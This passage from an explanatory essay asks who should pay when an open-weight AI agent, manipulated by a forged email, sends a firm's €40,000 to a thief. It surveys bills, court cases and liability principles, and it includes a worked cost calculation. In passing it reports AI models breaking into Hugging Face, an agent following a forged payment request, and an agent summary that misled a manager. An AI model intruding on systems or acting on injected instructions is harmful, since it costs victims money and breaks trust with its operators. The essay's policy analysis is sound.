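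Safe harbours instead protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) describes a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published their model's design specifications. Open-weight developers would not qualify automatically, because publishing weights does not necessarily disclose the design specifications.

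| Proposal | Latest reported status | Likely effect on the €40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lummis's safe harbour | Introduced June 2025 | Could protect Meta if it met the disclosure condition |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 | Could allow a claim against Meta or the bookkeeping company, if "harm" includes this loss |
| Draft with strict liability | Not yet introduced when Barnes & Thornburg described it | Could spare a claimant from proving carelessness, if it covers this loss |
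| Duty of care for AI companies | Under negotiation, September 2026 | Would depend on whether the duty extended to strangers' money |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced September 2026 | Could help a court judge whether the firm was careful |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced by 1 October 2026 | Probably none, since the agent used a valid key and hacked nothing |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Could help the supplier sue Meta |

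Most Republicans at the September hearing were more worried about falling behind China than about liability. AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House a day earlier, but President Trump called these "morally binding", and the supplier could not sue over a moral commitment.

Strict liability also leaves victims uncompensated when the defendant cannot pay. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, which most countries require of drivers. Compulsory insurance would suit large developers and hosts, but no authority has a list of the people who run open-weight models, and an insurer would want to know how each of them had set their agent's permissions. The EU's directive does not require insurance, but it requires the European Commission to report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available.

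### Should American hosts be liable for Chinese models?

In 2025, the Trump administration considered an executive order that would make US hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability for "resulting breaches". The idea returned after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that officials were again considering action on cybersecurity grounds. On 3 September, Sharma still listed an order on host liability among the measures under consideration.

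Supporters of restrictions cite security and the alleged theft of American technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly training on the outputs of US models. Host liability also has a practical attraction, because American courts can reach an American cloud company much more easily than a developer in Beijing. A host that had to pay for breaches would have a strong reason to test a model before offering it.

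Opponents argue that restrictions would reduce innovation and competition. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) opposes a ban because Chinese open-weight models are cheap, can run on a company's own hardware and are useful for security work. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on closed models prevented Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, so it examined more than 17,000 recorded events with Z.AI's GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

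The order would also have placed liability on a party that controls only part of the environment. A host can test weights for hidden behaviour and secure its own servers, but it cannot guarantee what a customer's harness will do with a payment key. If "resulting breaches" included those caused by the customer's mistakes, hosts would probably drop Chinese models or raise prices, and some customers would run the models on their own machines, where nobody offers a guarantee. Liability limited to faults in the host's own service would be much easier to defend.

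The administration also considered restricting transactions with Chinese developers through the Commerce Department's Entity List and issuing an official advisory against using their models. In August, Axios described the question as far from resolved. According to Sharma, the restrictions Congress had passed by September concerned the government's own purchases and included an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems.

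### What have courts decided?

In a related case in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over Character.AI, a chatbot app her son had used before his death. The judge also allowed her claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component of the app. She alleged that Google had contributed money, staff and technology to the app's maker, whereas a developer of open weights may never hear from the people who build on its model.

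In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights anyone can download, was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. That case was about how the developer made the model, while San Francisco's case over sexual images was against websites.

None of these cases decides whether a developer or host of open weights must pay for what another party's agent does. To test this, a supplier would have to spend heavily on lawyers and experts to pursue Meta for €40,000, when it could more easily invoice the firm again.

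## On what principle should responsibility be divided?

Under current law, the kitchen-equipment firm will probably bear most of the loss of the €40,000 that its agent sent to a thief. People who write about open-weight models mostly argue from one of four principles about who should be responsible. They assign responsibility to whoever controls the relevant part of the system, whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whoever made the irreversible choice to release the weights, or whoever profits.

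### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues for the first principle in *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay on his website, dri.es. People decide which tools a model can use and whether it needs approval, so he would hold each of them responsible for the decisions they control. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, distributors for a model's origin and the integrity of its files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

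He compares this with road safety. Car makers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many US states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts somebody. EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a newsletter essay, makes a similar comparison with earthquakes. Many parties had a duty to make buildings safe against a known threat, even though people can blame the earthquake when the buildings collapse.

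This principle seems fair because nobody has to answer for something they could not change. Meta, for example, could not have switched the importer's approvals back on. But the person in control may be unable to meet that responsibility. The importer's contractor may not understand the setting and may be unable to pay €40,000, and the operator of an exposed server may be impossible to identify. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which liability falls on the nearest human operator despite their limited control. An example would be a manager who approved a payment because the agent's summary of the forged email was misleading.

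Buytaert's scheme works best when a company sells a finished agent, because the company then sets the permissions and the customer only has to avoid misusing it. The importer assembled its own agent, so it has the responsibilities of a product builder but lacks the staff such a company would have.

A party may also have chosen to give up control. If responsibility depended only on who has control now, a developer could reduce its responsibility by releasing the weights, and a harness maker could do the same by leaving every safety setting to the user. Buytaert avoids this by treating the release as a decision that the developer controls.

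### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party who can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with a steam train that sets fire to crops. If the cheapest way to prevent the fires is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, it might make sense to put most of the liability on the farmer.

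The purpose of liability here is to change behaviour, so it helps only if it makes the party who pays more careful. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use an economic model to examine whether developers or operators should be liable when an AI system's false output causes harm. They find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell's work, adds that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party not exposed to liability will tend to invest too little in prevention.

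Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* applies this principle to hosts, arguing that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse. That is plausible when a customer generates thousands of phishing emails, but a host is poorly placed to spot one false request to update a supplier's bank details.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 operators use the same harness and each faces $500 of expected harm a year. Each could remove 90% of it with $50 of effort, for example by restricting what the agent's keys can do, but only one in five does. The harness maker could instead spend $200,000 on a safer default that removes 80% of the harm for everyone.

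A careful operator costs $100 a year in total, made up of $50 of effort and $50 of remaining harm. A careless operator costs $500. The total without the safer default is therefore:

(20,000 × $100) + (80,000 × $500) = $42 million

If the maker introduces the default and operators do nothing further, each still faces $100 of harm:

$200,000 + (100,000 × $100) = $10.2 million

The table compares these with other combinations. Where operators take care in addition to the default, they are assumed to remove 90% of the remaining harm.

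| Situation | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | $0 | $50m | $50m |
| One in five operators is careful | $1m | $41m | $42m |
| Every operator is careful | $5m | $5m | $10m |
| Safer default only | $0.2m | $10m | $10.2m |
| Safer default, and one in five operators is careful | $1.2m | $8.2m | $9.4m |
| Safer default, and every operator is careful | $5.2m | $1m | $6.2m |

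Operators' care beats the default only if more than 99.5% of them take it. If all of them did, the total would be $200,000 lower than with the default alone, which would make operators the cheapest cost avoiders. But a rule that made operators liable would have to change the behaviour of nearly 80,000 people, while a rule for the harness maker would have to change one decision.

Combining the two gives the lowest total, which supports Shavell's point that everyone should have some exposure. Even with the default in place, another $50 of effort would save each operator $90.

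The result changes if operators switch the default off. Suppose that those who do so take no other precautions, and that everyone else relies on the default alone. Each operator who switches it off adds $400 of harm, so the total becomes:

$10.2 million + ($40 million × share who switch it off)

If a tenth of operators switch the default off, the total is $14.2 million, and if half do, it is $30.2 million. The total reaches the original $42 million when about 80% switch the default off. The table leaves out the cost of interrupted work, and the default would also stop being worthwhile if that cost exceeded $318 a year for the average operator. A harness maker therefore has good reason to design a default that operators will tolerate, such as one that prompts them about payments but not about every file the agent opens.

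An operator who switches off a safeguard also has a weaker claim against its maker. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which proposes rules for agents that act on people's behalf, would make account holders responsible for "knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations". It would make the agent's provider responsible for missing logs and for actions outside the agent's authorised scope. The word "knowingly" could matter to the importer, because its contractor turned off the approvals and may not have told the importer.

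The calculation applies more to mistakes than to deliberate harm. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* points out that one design change can spare every user the need for constant care, but that a malicious user can find a way around it. A criminal who runs Kimi K3 to attack other people's computers will switch the default off. The importer is honest and would leave it on, but thieves would look for emails that get past it, so the 80% reduction might shrink over time.

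### Does AI break the test?

*The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* (Segal, 2026) argues that courts applying this test to AI tend to choose the wrong party. In ordinary accidents, the person best placed to prevent the harm was often also best placed to weigh the costs and benefits of preventing it. With AI, a doctor or loan officer may look like the cheapest cost avoider because they are the most visible person when the harm occurs, but they have little control over the risks built into the system.

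Segal would instead concentrate liability on the "best algorithmic risk governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and manage risk across the whole system. Signs of such a party include control over the training data, model architecture and monitoring infrastructure, and the ability to see risks across the whole user population.

One company may meet all these criteria for a closed service, but nobody does for a self-hosted open-weight model. The developer controlled the training data and architecture, the operator controls any monitoring, and no one can see all the users. Under Segal's test, the developer might still be the nearest match, but it would lack the information that makes the test attractive.

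In practice, nobody has real versions of the numbers in the table. Operators rarely have to report losses, so a court or regulator would have to guess how much harm a safer default would prevent. A rough guess is enough when the gap is as wide as $42 million against $10.2 million, but real cases may be much closer.

### Whoever chose to release the weights

A developer's decision to publish weights differs from most later decisions because nobody can reverse it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that open release gives the world all of a model's capabilities, including any that malicious fine-tuning might bring out. People may discover the most effective ways to draw out those capabilities only after the release, so the developer decides without knowing everything it is giving away.

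This is a strong reason to require care before release, but a weaker reason to make the developer pay for everything that happens afterwards. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. He also imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and negligently fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, after which a patient is misdiagnosed. If developers were strictly liable for misuse and modification, they would have to pay in both cases, and he thinks virtually no court would accept that.

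He prefers negligence, which lets a court consider whether the release was reasonable given its benefits to other people as well as its risks. Those benefits matter for open weights because most of the benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Meta's published figure for prompt injection attacks helps careful operators, but a supplier's lawyer could use it to show that Meta knew of the danger. He therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' safety work in advance, instead of relying on lawsuits alone.

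A duty on whoever releases the weights must also be enforceable against them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. American or European rules could affect the developers of these models if they want to do business in those markets, but the rules would have less effect on a developer that only publishes files from Beijing.

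### Whoever profits

In a 1944 case about an exploding soft-drink bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, suggests that this reasoning extends to most companies that train and deploy AI. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a more direct approach called unjust enrichment, under which a court could take away profits that a company made unjustly at others' expense.

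Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), bases responsibility on both profit and the ability to prevent harm. He would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault, through a scheme modelled on workers' compensation. The scheme has three conditions: the business is the cheapest cost avoider whom liability can influence, consumers do not respond to the risk, and insurers can cover the remaining harm.

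Logue would not extend this scheme to financial advice, because a market crash hurts many people at once and no insurer can cover it. A stolen supplier payment is harder to classify because the loss is purely financial, but such thefts usually affect one firm at a time and insurers already cover payment fraud. That could change if a flaw in a popular model exposed thousands of firms to the same forged email.

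Traynor's argument depends on the product having a price. A bottler can add a fraction of a cent to each bottle to pay for insurance, but Meta can't do this with a free download and would have to recover the cost from its other businesses. A managed host or a company that sells a finished agent could include the cost in its prices.

It can also be hard to say who profits. Alibaba gives away Qwen to attract cloud customers, hosts charge for running other companies' models, and the importer saves a clerk's time. A volunteer who maintains a free harness may earn nothing, even if its default settings cause more losses than anyone else's decision. A rule based only on profit would give that volunteer no reason to change those settings.

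### What does the "governance inversion" justify?

In its scan of Ollama servers, SentinelLABS found a pattern it calls "governance inversion," in which accountability is spread across thousands of home networks and server rooms while dependence is concentrated on a few developers' models. Most governance frameworks assume the reverse, with a few central services drawing on many suppliers. In the scan, 40,694 hosts had both Llama and Qwen2 models, and 48% of hosts had the same compression format.

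Even if operators are too scattered to hold accountable, that alone does not justify moving their responsibility to developers. Concentration shows where one repair would help the most people, but not who caused a problem. Much of the danger that SentinelLABS describes comes from servers that strangers can use without a password. No model developer chose that setting, and Meta could not close those servers by improving Llama.

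Many users also depend on the same software besides the models. Every server in the scan ran Ollama, because the researchers searched only for Ollama, so a change to its login settings could protect users of every model family. Someone other than the developer may also have made the compressed copies that many people run. The inversion therefore supports making whoever maintains a widely shared component responsible for flaws in it.

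SentinelLABS asks for monitoring after release, processes for disclosing vulnerabilities, and ways to coordinate responses to large-scale misuse, but it does not call for developers to be liable for what operators do. Buytaert's account of Drupal shows how disclosure can work when a project has no control over its users. The security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes a warning and tells site owners to upgrade.

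A developer of open weights could do much the same by preparing corrected weights, then warning operators through hubs and harness makers. Better documentation would not be enough, because a model card the contractor read at installation cannot describe a flaw found six months later. The evidence supports a duty to accept reports, investigate them and publish fixes or warnings, but it gives little support to making Meta pay because the importer's contractor turned off an approval.

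### Selective openness or unrestricted release?

Advocates of selective openness want developers to show that a model is safe enough before they publish its weights. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers currently decide this by their own judgment, without shared standards. OpenAI tested a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

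Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. For the most dangerous ones, they suggest giving the weights only to verified researchers, as some medical databases do with sensitive records. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. This approach bases responsibility mainly on the irreversible choice to release, since the developer must justify that choice in advance.

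Gomes replies that restriction does not achieve its purpose if people have no supervised alternative, because they may turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers or private machines, where nobody can audit what they do. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people evade workplace bans, but it is indirect evidence about open weights, because a banned website is much easier to reach than a model whose weights nobody has published.

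Gomes's argument is stronger for models that people can already download, because restricting those models mainly affects people who obey the restriction. He also accepts that subsidized, monitored cloud access would keep more users where someone can audit them. This resembles the controlled access Özcan and colleagues propose, although Gomes trusts safeguards built into computer chips more than limits on distribution.

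The technology industry's July 2026 open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, opposes "premature restrictions". It accepts that open weights carry real risks but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The signatories include Ollama, OpenClaw and OpenCode, whose default settings affect how much an agent or a stranger can do. Yet the letter proposes no duty to make defaults safer.

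Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also opposes a ban on open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to misuse them, but he doubts that wide access always favours defenders. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending a population could take years. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. MacCarthy also wants open models tested. To the objection that users can strip out safeguards, MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can remove them from closed models too.

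Both camps have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones, and reports critics' fear that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. OpenAI nevertheless signed the industry letter. Cloud companies and chip makers that signed it can expect more business if more people run their own models. In late September, Anthropic published a report calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. These interests are a reason to ask for independent tests, but they do not show that either side is wrong.

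Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition. The second is also hard to meet, because other developers may soon release something similar. Hedlin cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

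Buytaert uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or comparable harm to whole systems, and he explicitly excludes fraud. The importer's loss would therefore never justify blocking a release under his test. Selective openness would not have prevented the loss either, since a developer's model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and the importer could still give it a key to the payment records.

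### Where the principles agree

The table sets out the main principle behind each proposal, and a second principle that supports the same duty.

| Proposal | Who would have the duty | Main principle | Second principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buytaert's layered rules | Each party, for its own decisions | Control | Cheapest prevention, if that party is competent |
| Safer harness defaults | Harness makers | Cheapest prevention | Control, because the maker chooses the default |
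| More reliance on hosts to stop abuse | Managed hosts | Cheapest prevention | Control, because the host can end access |
| Segal's risk governor | The party best placed to manage risk at scale | Cheapest prevention, in a revised form | Control over the system's design |
| Flaw reporting and fixes | Developers and makers of shared software | Cheapest prevention | Control over the official version |
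| Mandatory testing before release | Developers of very capable models | Control, which is greatest before release | Irreversible choice, if the weights will be public |
| Staged or selective release | Developers of the most dangerous models | Irreversible choice | Control over who receives the weights |
| Logue's compensation for injuries | Manufacturers and deployers | Profit, because they can insure and charge for the risk | Cheapest prevention |

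The case for safer harness defaults is especially strong because it holds whether responsibility falls to whoever has control or to whoever can prevent harm most easily. If the maker also sells the harness, the principle that responsibility follows profit supports the same duty. Testing before release has similarly broad support, since the developer still has full control and every later user can draw on the same test results.

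The principles conflict most over who should pay the €40,000. Under the control principle, the firm and its contractor would pay, because they set the permissions. The firm could probably also have prevented this theft most cheaply, by giving the agent a key that could not change bank details. But if thousands of similar firms made the same mistake, a safer default in the harness might have been cheaper, and there would be a better case for making the harness maker pay. Meta would pay if responsibility depended only on the release decision, while the host, the bookkeeping company or the firm itself might pay if it depended on profit.

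The party with a duty to prevent harm need not be the party that pays for it. Volunteers who maintain a free harness could reasonably be required to ship it with approvals switched on, even though they could never repay every firm that lost money. The importer could insure against the remaining losses, and its insurer could charge less if the approvals stayed on.
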